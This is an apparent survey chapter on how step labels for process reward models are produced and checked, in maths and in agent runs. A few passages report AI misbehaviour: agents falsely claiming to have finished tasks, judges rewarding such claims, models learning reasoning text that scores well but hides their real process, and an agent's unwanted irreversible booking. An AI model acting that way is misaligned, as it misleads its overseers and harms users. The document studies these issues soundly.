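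This is far below DeepMind's 92%. If the first mistake is at step 5 and an annotator places it at step 7, the PRM learns to score steps 5 and 6 as correct. For a dataset like this, it makes sense to have at least two people label each solution and discuss the cases where they choose different steps.

Exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and abandons it, caused the most disagreement in the pilot discussions. Yeadon and colleagues decided to count false claims made during a failed attempt as mistakes, but not the failed attempt itself. They also dropped two extra questions, about the solution's coherence and the type of error, because the answers carried little information. About 92% of the coherence judgements were the same, and about three quarters of the answers on error type fell into two categories.

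Projects differ on whether a claim that the model doesn't justify counts as a mistake. Yeadon and colleagues don't mark a plausible claim as wrong just because its proof is missing. Pandit and colleagues do, because a competition jury would take off marks for it. Annotators for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced proofs, are instructed to treat such claims cautiously and to record every relevant issue up to the first fatal error, instead of stopping at a minor defect. Each rule is workable, but the same missing proof could end the labelling under one and go unmarked under another.

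Solutions with correct answers are still the hardest to judge. In Yeadon and colleagues' final dataset, 154 of the 237 solutions had a correct answer, and 24 of those contained faulty reasoning. The lead author had to settle the label for 16 of the 24.

Showing the correct answer may not help detect faulty reasoning in solutions that reach the right answer. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models check solutions for mistakes, with and without seeing the correct answer. Seeing it helped the models detect about 30 percentage points more of the faulty solutions with wrong answers, but there was no sign of improvement on solutions with right answers and faulty reasoning.

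Seven of the models were then given a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, and they flagged mistakes 66 percentage points less often than when given the true answer. They seem to have relied heavily on whether the solution's answer matched the one they were given. People may behave differently, but a team that shows annotators the correct answer should separately check how well they label solutions that reach it.

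Expert labelling is also slow and expensive. *MathDebugger* (2025), which studied errors in machine-written maths data, employed 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers for two months at a cost of about $50,000. Its annotators judged the questions and looked for the earliest error that invalidated an answer. For Hard2Verify, experts took about 90 minutes to label each solution, and reviews took another 63 minutes. The total was more than 500 hours for 200 solutions containing 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. At the same rate per solution, a dataset with as many solutions as PRM800K would take about 190,000 hours, which is a strong reason to let language models produce at least some of the labels.

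## Can machine-made step labels replace human ones?

Experts can take hours to label the steps of a single solution, so many teams that train PRMs get their labels from software. There are two main methods. In rollout labelling, a language model continues a solution from a given step several times, and the step's score depends on how many continuations reach the right answer. In judge labelling, a language model reads the solution and marks each step, much as an annotator would.

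### Scoring a step by what follows it

Wang, Li and colleagues introduced rollout labelling in *Math-Shepherd* (2023). To label a step, they gave a model the problem and the solution up to that step and had it write N different endings. Software then compared each final answer with the known one. There are two ways to turn the result into a label:

- soft label = number of endings with the right answer / N
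- hard label = 1 if at least one ending has the right answer, otherwise 0

Take the school trip problem again, where step 5 calculates 15% of 240 as 34 instead of 36. Suppose the model writes eight endings from there, and in six of them it corrects the slip and reaches the right price. The wrong step then gets a soft label of 0.75 and a hard label of 1. A correct step in a difficult problem can do much worse if the model rarely manages to finish from there:

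| Step | Right answers from 8 endings | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and easy to continue | 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Wrong, but the model usually corrects it | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Correct, but hard to continue | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Correct, but too hard for this model to continue | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

A rollout label measures the chance of success from a given step, which depends on both the step and the model that completes the solution.

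Sampling more endings doesn't always make hard labels more accurate. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer from a wrong step. With four endings, the chance that at least one succeeds and the step is wrongly labeled correct is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With eight, it is 57%. If a correct step has the same 10% chance, extra endings make its hard label more likely to be right. Wang, Li and colleagues marked 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand. Hard labels matched theirs 86% of the time with four endings, but accuracy fell as they added more, which they attributed to wrong steps being labeled correct.

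The labels were still good enough to train on. When Wang, Li and colleagues used their PRM to reward Mistral-7B, a small language model, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH problems. Using an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%. A PRM trained on rollout labels was also better at choosing among solutions to MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K. But the rollout-labeled dataset was four times as large, and its solutions came from models like the ones tested, whereas PRM800K's came from GPT-4.

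Rollouts replace annotators' time with computing time. Labelling three million solutions of seven steps each, with eight endings per step, takes 168 million endings. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces this number by using a binary search to find the first mistake. The model continues from the middle of a wrong solution. If any ending reaches the correct answer, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first. For a 16-step solution, this takes four rounds of eight endings (32) instead of 16 rounds (128). In the school trip example, however, the search would miss the mistake in step 5 because the model can recover from it.

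### Having a language model mark the steps

A judge can reject the arithmetic in step 5 even if later steps would repair it. It also needs to read the solution only once and doesn't need a known final answer. But the accuracy of its labels depends on how well it can find mistakes.

Untrained judges can be erratic. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Changing a few words in the instructions could move a judge's score by three or four points out of 100. Some judges solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution they were given, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of space without reaching a verdict.

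*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the term "generative PRM" for a model that writes a critique of a step and then scores it. This makes the distinction between a judge and a PRM less clear, because the same kind of model can label training data or score solutions directly.

### ProcessBench, a test marked by experts

To compare sources of labels, researchers need solutions in which people have already found the first mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,400 such solutions, written by 12 open models for problems ranging from school maths to olympiads. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions.

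Three annotators labelled each solution in ProcessBench. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more until three people gave the same answer, and discarded the solution if this never happened. The team discarded about 30% of solutions, most of them under this rule. Among the solutions that remained, the first three annotators had all agreed on 95.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed ones from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. ProcessBench is therefore a good test for mistakes that experts can agree on, but provides little evidence about more disputed ones.

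A model must identify the first wrong step or judge the whole solution correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so it can't score well by approving everything. For example, a model that finds the first mistake in 24.7% of flawed solutions and accepts 97.1% of correct ones scores 39.4.

### Rollout, judge and human labels compared

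Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label. They tested each PRM on ProcessBench, which their team, Qwen at Alibaba, also built. They also had each PRM choose among eight solutions per problem across seven sets of questions.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 | F1 on GSM8K part | F1 on Omni-MATH part |
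|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 | 62.5 | 7.7 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 |
| Judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 |

Human labels gave the best ProcessBench score with the least data. Rollout labels did best on easy problems, but their score dropped the most on hard ones. Rollouts and the judge can be compared directly because both labelled the same solutions. The human labels, from PRM800K, cover different solutions to different problems, so their 10-point lead over the judge may not come entirely from who did the labelling. They also use ProcessBench's first-error format, which could raise their score.

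In the best-of-8 column, the Qwen team's three main datasets rank in the opposite order. The differences are small, and none of these PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Still, a team that measured only final answers would have concluded that human labels were slightly worse than rollouts.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Best-of-8 counts these as successes, so approving them doesn't lower a PRM's score, and a PRM that rejects them may choose a worse answer. Such solutions are common in hard problems. Among solutions with a correct final answer, ProcessBench's annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, 18.8% from MATH, 32.2% from OlympiadBench and 51.8% from Omni-MATH.

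ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. Based on the published rates, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the mistake in about 19 of them, while the one trained on PRM800K found it in about 174. Training on rollout labels makes a PRM miss these mistakes, because those labels count a step as correct if it leads to the right answer.

This also affects how to combine step scores. Multiplying them works for human and judge labels, but a rollout score already estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last step's score worked better for PRMs trained on rollouts. Scoring solutions this way in effect turns those PRMs into outcome reward models.

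### Making the machine labels agree

The Qwen team then combined the two substitutes, keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge placed the first mistake at the same step. This removed about 60% of the 860,000 solutions, yet a PRM trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Their finished 7B model, built with this filter from a larger pool, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the model of the same size trained on PRM800K. In best-of-8 selection, it scored 67.6%, beating majority voting. Its training data contained no human step labels. Some of its lead may come from familiarity, because Qwen models wrote its training solutions and many of the solutions in ProcessBench. But the result is strong evidence that machine labels can replace human ones for training PRMs on problems with known answers.

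The team also tried different cut-offs for the rollouts. The most lenient rule, which accepts a step if any of eight endings succeeds, worked best, even though it wrongly accepts step 5 of the school trip problem. Results got worse as the rule became stricter, presumably because stricter rules rejected too many correct steps in difficult problems. Once the data had been filtered, hard labels also clearly beat soft ones.

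Other projects address the same weaknesses. *SCAN* (2025) tries to reduce the noise in rollout labels and the computation needed to produce them. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge on step labels derived from checked final answers, so the judge learns from rollouts instead of relying on its existing ability.

### Checking steps against a reference solution

Many maths datasets include a worked solution, which rollouts don't use. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, AAAI 2026) gives that solution to a judge. For each step, the judge finds the matching part of the worked solution, explains how the two compare, and marks the step right or wrong. One step may correspond to several in the worked solution, and the instructions allow for valid alternative methods.

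SPARE used an average of 4,591 tokens and 15.5 seconds on MATH solutions, while rollouts used 10,569 tokens and 40.5 seconds. The researchers checked both methods' labels against their own and found them equally accurate, at about 76% on 56 MATH examples and 87% on 30 GSM8K examples.

But the methods made different mistakes. Where a step matched a single part of the reference, rollouts caught 85% of the wrong steps but accepted only 67% of the correct ones, while SPARE caught 70% and accepted 84%. Rollouts rejected many correct steps because the model writing the endings was weak and often failed even from a correct step. With a stronger model, rollouts would accept wrong steps more often, as in the school trip example. Because the errors differ, Rizvi and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

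The resulting PRMs improved answer selection in mathematics, questions that combine several facts, and spatial puzzles. The gains over an outcome reward model were mostly small. On MATH, for example, accuracy rose from 23.8% to 24.1%.

The ProcessBench results were much weaker. The better SPARE model scored 27.1 on the MATH part, compared with 62.6 for the model trained on human labels, and 23.9 against 44.3 on Omni-MATH. SPARE's model was smaller and had about a sixth as much training data, so the labels aren't the only difference. It found the first mistake in only 11% to 16% of flawed solutions. Rizvi and colleagues emphasise that their models accept sound solutions about as reliably as the human-trained one does, but a model that rarely flags mistakes will accept most sound solutions anyway.

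### What ThinkPRM still takes from people

Khalifa and colleagues used human labels to filter machine-written training data for ThinkPRM. A reasoning model wrote critiques of solutions from PRM800K, marking every step. The researchers kept a critique only if all its marks matched the human labels and it wasn't too long, and stopped once they had 1,000. These covered about 8,000 step labels, around 1% of PRM800K.

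Fine-tuning on the 1,000 critiques made ThinkPRM better at finding mistakes than a conventional PRM trained on all 712,000 labels, by up to eight points on ProcessBench. It was also better at selecting answers in two subjects it hadn't trained on, by 8% in physics and 4.5% in programming. The physics test had only 86 questions, so the lead there was about seven answers.

The human labels mattered because they caught critiques that reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept any critique whose verdict on the last step matched whether the final answer was correct. This gave them 128,000 critiques, compared with 65,000 when they checked every step, but the verifier trained on the larger set was substantially worse.

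Collecting eight thousand labels is practical. It would take about 77 hours of human work if each critique covered a different solution and each solution took as long to label as the 15-step PRM800K example. The real figure would be higher, because some solutions never produce a matching critique. Those are probably the hardest ones for the model to judge, so the filter favours mistakes the model can already find.

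ThinkPRM has drawbacks too. It takes more compute than a conventional PRM because it writes a long critique every time it scores a solution, rather than outputting a single number. Once it has marked one step wrong, it is also more likely to mark the following steps wrong.

### Step labels outside mathematics

Most of these methods need a known answer, a worked solution or a judge that is good at the subject, and all three are easiest to find in mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a test for science and logic, with 3,595 solutions across nine fields, averaging 13.7 steps each.

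An annotator needed about 10 minutes per solution and earned $2 ($12 an hour). Three people labelled each solution, so labelling it took at least half an hour of work and cost at least $6. When they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could change their labels over two rounds. The team still discarded about 15% of the solutions. At these rates, labelling the benchmark would have cost about $25,000 and taken about 2,100 hours, not counting the discussions. The annotators had bachelor's degrees and took about 44 seconds per step, far less than the experts who labelled olympiad solutions for Hard2Verify.

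| Model | ProcessBench (mathematics) | LSR-Ben (science and logic) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B PRM trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 18.7 |
| Qwen's 72B PRM | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM, trained on several subjects | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, reasoning first | 84.4 | 64.4 |

Every model did worse outside mathematics, including the one trained on human labels, so human labels alone don't ensure that a model does as well in new subjects. Part of the drop may be due to length, because LSR-Ben's solutions have almost twice as many steps, which gives a model more chances to pick the wrong step.

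General language models would now make better judges in these fields than existing PRMs, but their errors could bias a dataset. In flawed solutions, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the first mistake 42% of the time. The four best PRMs did this 23% of the time on average, and more often missed the mistake. If a team used GPT-5.5's marks as first-error labels, it would train the PRM to reject many correct steps. The team would find this problem if it had people label a few hundred solutions before it paid for the rest of the labels.

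### Checkable answers and the demand for PRMs

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers has reduced the need for step labels of any kind. Software compares the language model's final answer with the known one, or runs its program against tests, and the model is rewarded if it passes. This method became prominent in 2025 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The method requires no annotators or reward model, and the checker doesn't have to be retrained as the language model changes. Since PRMs had brought only limited improvement as training rewards, developers working on mathematics and code had little reason to pay for step labels.

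Zheng and colleagues point out that this approach rewards every solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step. Their figure of 51.8% on Omni-MATH comes from models released in 2024. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected in 2026 still included some. Checkers also don't help with proofs in ordinary language or with advice, which have no final answer to compare.

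Research on PRMs continues, mainly for choosing between solutions and finding mistakes. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that step labels remain particularly important for ProcessBench. A PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which are automatic guesses, scored very low on it. The best overall result came from Qwen's PRM, which was trained on a large set of step labels. Those labels came from rollouts and a judge, so the result is evidence for the value of good step labels, not specifically human ones.

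Human labels still have a clearer role in evaluation. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains PRMs without known answers, but still tests them on ProcessBench, where experts marked the mistakes. If a judge model marked them instead, PRMs would score better for missing the same mistakes as the judge.

### Should training reward the written reasoning?

Lightman and colleagues valued step labels for more than improving accuracy. They argued that process supervision directly rewards a model for reasoning in ways that people endorse, while outcome supervision rewards any method that reaches the right answer. Process supervision should also make the reasoning easier to follow, since annotators reject steps they can't check.

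Some developers now avoid rewarding a model's reasoning, out of concern that the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well but no longer shows how it reached its answer. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's 2023 project used its PRM only to select finished solutions, which doesn't change the model that wrote them. Developers can also reward clear steps in the solution written for the user without rewarding the chain of thought that comes before it. They can still use step labels to measure how often the chain of thought goes wrong, as long as they keep the results out of training. But fine-tuning a model on the chains of thought that a PRM scored highest does reward the written reasoning, even without reinforcement learning.

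## How are long agent runs shown and labelled?

An agent's step is an action, such as clicking a button or running a command, and its result. The full sequence of steps is the agent's trajectory. An annotator can usually check a line of mathematics using only the problem and the lines above it, but judging an agent's step may require more than the record up to that point. The record can omit some of an action's effects, as when a click on "Save" changes a file that never appears on screen. Later steps can also matter, because a search that looks pointless may turn up a fact the agent uses ten actions later.

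An agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can replace a wrong line of algebra without harm, but an agent may already have sent the wrong email or deleted an essential file. Rollout labels are also harder to produce for agents, because continuing from the same step several times requires restoring the computer or website to the same state each time.

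### A booking with a repaired mistake

Suppose a user asks an agent to book one night at a hotel in Leeds on 12 June, with free cancellation. The agent takes seven actions:

1. It searches for hotels in Leeds.
2. It opens the page of a suitable hotel.
3. It picks 12 July in the calendar.
4. It selects a room with free cancellation.
5. It notices the date in the summary and changes it to 12 June.
6. It enters the guest's details.
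7. It confirms the booking.

The user gets the right room, but the labels depend heavily on the method:

| Method | Labels for actions 1 to 7 | What a reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | One label for the run: success | Runs like this one succeed |
| First error, with everything after it marked wrong | + + − − − − − | Repairing the date and confirming the booking were mistakes |
| First error, with nothing after it labelled | + + − | Picking July was a mistake |
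| Every action on its own merits | + + − + + + + | Picking July was a mistake and the repair was good |
| Every action, with the error carried forward until the repair | + + − − + + + | The same, and choosing a room for the wrong month was also bad |

Potato's default mode produces the row of five minus signs from a single click. Its documentation recommends this mode for teams that want speed and can assume an error is unrecoverable, but that assumption is false for this run. In the mode for rating each step, the annotator makes seven judgements for the same run. Neither mode determines how to treat action 4, so the guidelines need a rule for it.

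The difference matters if the team uses a PRM to choose the agent's next action. After action 4, the agent could correct the date or confirm the July booking. Potato's default labels would mark both as incorrect, so the PRM would not learn from them to prefer the correction. Either version of every-action labelling would favour the correction. An ORM could eventually learn the same preference, because runs that fix the date succeed and the others fail, but it would need many runs to learn which action determined the outcome.

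A run's outcome can mislead about the quality of its individual steps. In AgentProcessBench, human annotators labelled 4% to 14% of the steps in successful runs as wrong and 26% to 64% of the steps in failed runs as correct, depending on the type of task.

### Mistakes that the agent can't undo

Suppose the agent confirms a non-refundable room for July, notices the date is wrong, and books a second room for June. The user gets the June booking they asked for but is also billed for the July room.

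Projects disagree about whether a run succeeds if it completes the task but leaves an unwanted change that someone would have to fix. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a dataset of desktop runs from Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, counts such a run as a failure. In *OSReward*, by Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), it can count as a success but gets the lowest score for "alignment", a separate rating of whether the actions stayed within what the user wanted. The team found only one successful run with lasting damage and removed it as a safety concern, so their data can't show whether automatic judges notice this kind of harm.

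If an agent completes its task but also makes an extra booking, labelling the run only as a "success" would teach a reward model that the extra booking was acceptable. Recording the damage separately lets the team decide later how heavily to penalise it. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a set of 1,302 labelled web runs, has annotators answer separate questions about success, side effects and repetition.

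### Action, subgoal or whole run

A team can ask for a label on each action, each subgoal (such as "choose the date and room"), or the whole run. In the booking example, actions 3 to 5 would form one successful subgoal. Labelling them together saves two judgements but hides the wrong date.

Even a single action can be hard to define. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a coordinator agent passed questions to two other agents. The first searched for eight rounds and returned two useless answers. The second found the right name, and the coordinator asked it to confirm that the man was an actor. In its reasoning, the second agent called him a software engineer, but it answered "yes", and the run's final answer was correct.

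A label for the whole run would record a success. A label for each delegated question would flag the wasted searches but mark the confirmation as correct, because "yes" was the right answer. Only a label on the individual round of reasoning would flag the contradiction. Annotrace therefore breaks the record into its smallest steps and leaves out the larger steps that contain them, so annotators don't label the same work twice. The size of these steps depends on the software that recorded the run, so two teams could count different numbers of steps for the same agent.

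Each test item in *ToolPRMBench* (2026) contains the history of a run up to some point, followed by one correct and one incorrect next action. The item resembles a preference pair, but the two options are single actions instead of whole responses.

CUARewardBench defines a good action as one that raises the chance that the run will succeed:

P(success after the action) > P(success before it)

In the booking, picking July lowers that chance and correcting the date raises it. Annotators judge these probabilities themselves, rather than estimating them by sampling rollouts. Redundant actions should leave the chance unchanged, but annotators found them hard to identify reliably, so the team mostly left them out. It labelled only the most important steps, which were good actions that were not obvious and bad ones that looked reasonable. To keep costs down, it chose runs of fewer than 25 steps.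 The team collected 272 verdicts on whole runs and 346 step labels, which include bad actions in successful runs and good actions in failed ones. Because the labelled actions are unusually hard to judge, a model's accuracy on them is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary steps.

The outcome of a whole run is easier to agree on than the process that led to it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares an automatic checker with human labels and reports that they agreed less on the process than on the outcome in all three settings tested. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs. On average, they matched the final labels 85% of the time on what harm resulted and 67% on how the agent had failed.

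But agreement on outcome labels doesn't guarantee that the labels are right. An expert working on the verifier project rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench counts as successes and rejected eight. In one of the rejected runs, the task was to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent stopped at a phone screenshot.

### What the annotator needs to see

To catch that mistake, an annotator has to look closely at the picture the agent chose. Potato's *Web Agent Annotation* replays a web run one screenshot at a time. It circles in red where the agent clicked, outlines the target and shows the agent's stated reasoning beside the result. The annotator can jump between steps using a strip of thumbnails, and label buttons appear next to each step.

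Annotators need to see the screen before and after an action. The earlier screen shows what the agent could see when it chose the action, and the later one shows whether the action worked. If the calendar still shows June after the agent has clicked July, the click may have failed. Keeping the task in view also helps in a long run. Annotrace keeps the user's question and the agent's final answer in a sidebar while the annotator scrolls through the steps.

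Coding agents produce more text than annotators want to read. Potato's *Coding Agent Trace Annotation* collapses long outputs automatically, shows removed lines in red and added lines in green, and lists every file the agent touched. Collapsing can hide an error message in the middle of a test log, which may be the only sign that an action failed. A team could have the software keep lines containing errors visible.

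Potato's *Trajectory Evaluation* collects more detail about mistakes. The annotator marks a step as correct, partly correct or incorrect, then picks an error type and severity and writes a reason. In the example setup, a minor error takes 1 point off a score of 100, a major one 5 and a critical one 10. If the annotator marks the wrong date in the booking as a major error, the run scores 95 whether or not the agent repairs it.

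A follow-up question would separate the two cases. After marking a step as incorrect, the annotator could record whether the agent repaired the mistake, at which step, and whether any damage remained. Annotrace already supports questions that appear only after a particular answer. For the booking, the export would then link action 3 to action 5. If annotators had also labelled the remaining actions, the team could produce any row of the earlier table from the same annotation.

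### Two datasets of labelled tool use

Fan and colleagues had five language models attempt 200 tasks, ranging from questions that required searching Wikipedia to customer-service conversations. Two annotators with computer science training independently labelled every step in each of the 1,000 runs as +1 (correct and useful), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (wrong or harmful). Opening a valid web address that turns out to be down gets 0, because the attempt was reasonable. Repeating a failed action without changing anything gets −1. Later steps that depend on an error also get −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

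The annotators gave the same label to 89.1% of the 8,509 steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.767, and settled the rest by discussion. This agreement is high for such varied tasks, but the steps in a run aren't independent. Because of the carry-forward rule, annotators who both spot the same early mistake also agree on several later steps, while they disagree on all of those steps if only one of them spots it.

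In a pilot, annotators had also struggled with the more complex tasks, so the team showed them official solutions and labels from three language models. To check whether this had swayed them, a separate group labelled 100 runs without the models' labels and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the help mostly made the task easier and didn't introduce much bias. But the result is also consistent with some bias, since disagreement rose from 10.9% to 15.9% even though the comparison was with labels that two people had already discussed, which should have been more reliable than one person's.

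The carry-forward rule had mixed results when models did the labelling. Fan and colleagues had three models label eight runs per question and used the labels to help choose one run. Without the rule, accuracy fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with one model and from 58.5% to 52.8% with another, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with the third. The percentages fit a test of 53 questions, so these are changes of seven, three and two questions, which are too small to settle which rule is better.

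In *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), annotators corrected the agent's mistakes as it worked. At each step of 485 tasks, they marked the agent's reasoning, choice of tool and tool input as correct or incorrect. They rewrote anything that was wrong, and the agent continued from the corrected version. Every run therefore ends with a correct answer, and the original and corrected versions of a step can serve as a preference pair. In the booking example, though, the annotator would change July to June at action 3, so the data would contain no example of an agent noticing its own mistake.

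The researchers and three trusted annotators reviewed every example again and redid those where four leading models all disagreed with the recorded answer. Nath and colleagues also report that PRMs were better than ORMs at selecting runs, by 19% for an untuned agent and 11% for a fine-tuned one. They trained both on labels from a language model, so this is evidence for labelling steps but not for having people label them.

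### How OSReward used 800 hours

OSReward tests how well models judge whether an agent completed its task. It contains 1,019 runs on websites, Android phones, and Ubuntu and Windows computers, some of them 100 steps long. Each run is labelled as a whole, so the booking with the corrected date would pass. A separate efficiency score for successful runs would reflect the detour.

Six computer science graduate students labelled the runs. They divided the platforms among themselves and tried out the applications before judging any runs. This helps with hidden state, such as whether a program saves changes automatically. A purpose-built website replayed each run step by step. Annotators had to read every screenshot, thought and action, then give a verdict and explain it in writing. They failed any run in which the agent answered from memory or guessed without checking, even if the answer was right.

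Three annotators independently judged each of 1,128 runs, and all three agreed on 75% of them. For the other 282, two senior reviewers examined each run together and decided the verdict from the written reasons instead of counting votes. The reviewers discarded 109 runs with other problems.

Any two annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. Sun and colleagues also report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance, of 0.797. But with only two possible verdicts and that level of agreement, ordinary alpha can't exceed about 0.67. That is the fairer figure to compare with other datasets.

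The labelling, the reviews and a recheck of the hardest cases took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each run in the final set. The recheck found wrong verdicts on 18 of 373 runs, nearly 5%, even after the first round of review. The team kept 284 of the 373 rechecked runs as a separate hard set, and annotators had originally disagreed on most of these.

### How automatic judges compared with the human verdicts

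Sun and colleagues tested 27 vision-language models as judges, giving each the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions and the last five screenshots. They also trained their own reward model, OS-Shepherd-9B.

| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard set | Failures caught in hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 31.1% | 1.5% |
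| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7% | 39.4% | 14.1% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B (Qwen3.5-9B after training) | 86.1% | 60.2% | 57.6% |
| Marking every run as a failure | 56.8% | 69.7% | 100% |

Across all runs, the best models did about as well as one careful person. One person's first verdict matched the majority of the three annotators 92% of the time, although that majority included the person's own vote. On the hard set, no model did better than a rule that marked every run as a failure.

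About two-thirds of the errors came from accepting a task that the agent hadn't finished, often because the agent claimed that it had. The judgments depended much more on the agent's account than on the screen. Removing the text of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while changing which screenshots the judges saw changed it by less than half a point. A reward model with this bias would train agents to claim success convincingly, whether or not they had finished the task.

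OS-Shepherd-9B is much less lenient than the model it started from. It judges the whole set for $1.36, compared with about $100 for Claude Opus 4.8. The team trained it on nearly 100,000 examples without new human labels, keeping only runs on which almost all of the strong judges agreed. This filter removes many uncertain verdicts but can't remove mistakes the judges share, and Sun and colleagues found that the judges tended to fail on the same difficult runs.

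## Which screen designs help annotators judge more accurately?

Annotators who replay an agent's run see one action at a time, but those comparing two long chat responses usually get two columns of text and a row of buttons, and have to match up related sentences themselves. If each response has ten sentences, there are 100 possible pairings between them, and only a few matter. For example, one response may give the amount of an ingredient in its second sentence and the other in its ninth. The annotator then has to weigh the differences, such as a clearer explanation against a missing warning.

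People also read unevenly. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, used webcams to estimate where people looked as they compared responses side by side. On average, people paid most attention to the early part of a response, and moved on from it more slowly when the response was longer. Mistakes near the end of a long response are therefore probably the easiest to miss. People also read the left response faster than the right one, and some hardly read the responses.

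### An early attempt with highlighting

Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, tested a new screen with six in-house annotators at Google who had been picking the best of five summaries of web articles for at least six months. After interviewing them, the researchers made the text easier to read and let annotators click a word to highlight it wherever it appeared in the article and the summaries.

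Average kappa fell from 0.59 on the old screen to 0.46 on the new one. But the researchers had also made the task harder. Instead of picking one summary, annotators chose as many of the top summaries as they wanted and ranked them. They were also new to the screen, and kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether highlighting helped or hurt.

All six annotators said that highlighting was useful, but according to the usage logs, one never highlighted a word and another highlighted 509. Gooding and colleagues suspect that annotators may have felt they should praise a tool their employer had built. A team testing a new screen should therefore check how annotators use it as well as ask what they think of it.

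### Splitting responses into claims

DxHF, the interface by Shi and colleagues, does some of the matching for the annotator:

1. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each, keeping the original words as far as possible.
2. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for relevance to the user's request. The screen shows less relevant claims in lighter grey.
3. The software draws lines between similar claims in the two responses and labels each line with a keyword. When the annotator points at a claim, the screen highlights the claims linked to it.

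Suppose one response says, "Use a quarter of a cup of mashed banana for each egg, which will also sweeten the pancakes." DxHF would split this into a claim about the amount and a claim about sweetness. If the other response recommends a whole cup, a line labelled "banana" would connect the two amounts, so the annotator could see at once that they differ. The full responses stay on screen, and annotators open the claims with a button, so they can skip the claims when a comparison is easy.

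Shi and colleagues had 160 people judge five pairs on an ordinary screen and five with DxHF. Accuracy was 61.6% on the ordinary screen and 66.3% with DxHF, a gain of 4.7 points, but each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. Among the 138 participants who were not fully certain, including those who rated their certainty at 4 out of 5, the gain was 6.4 points.

The study used only ten pairs of responses. The researchers chose conversations that needed no specialist knowledge and had responses of similar length. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance differences between participants, but ten pairs are too few to show that it would carry over to other conversations.

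### What "accuracy" means here

A participant's choice counted as accurate when it matched the preferred response in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset. Each of these labels came from the one crowdworker who was having the conversation, although Shi and colleagues describe them as popular votes. Participants' 61.6% accuracy on the ordinary screen is close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

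Noisy labels can hide part of a real improvement. Suppose 75% of the HH-RLHF labels are right, and their errors have nothing to do with the participants' errors. If participants are right with probability a, then

agreement with the labels = 0.75 × a + 0.25 × (1 − a)

Agreement of 61.6% then means participants were right 73.2% of the time, and 66.3% means they were right 82.6% of the time. The true gain would be 9.4 points, twice the measured one.

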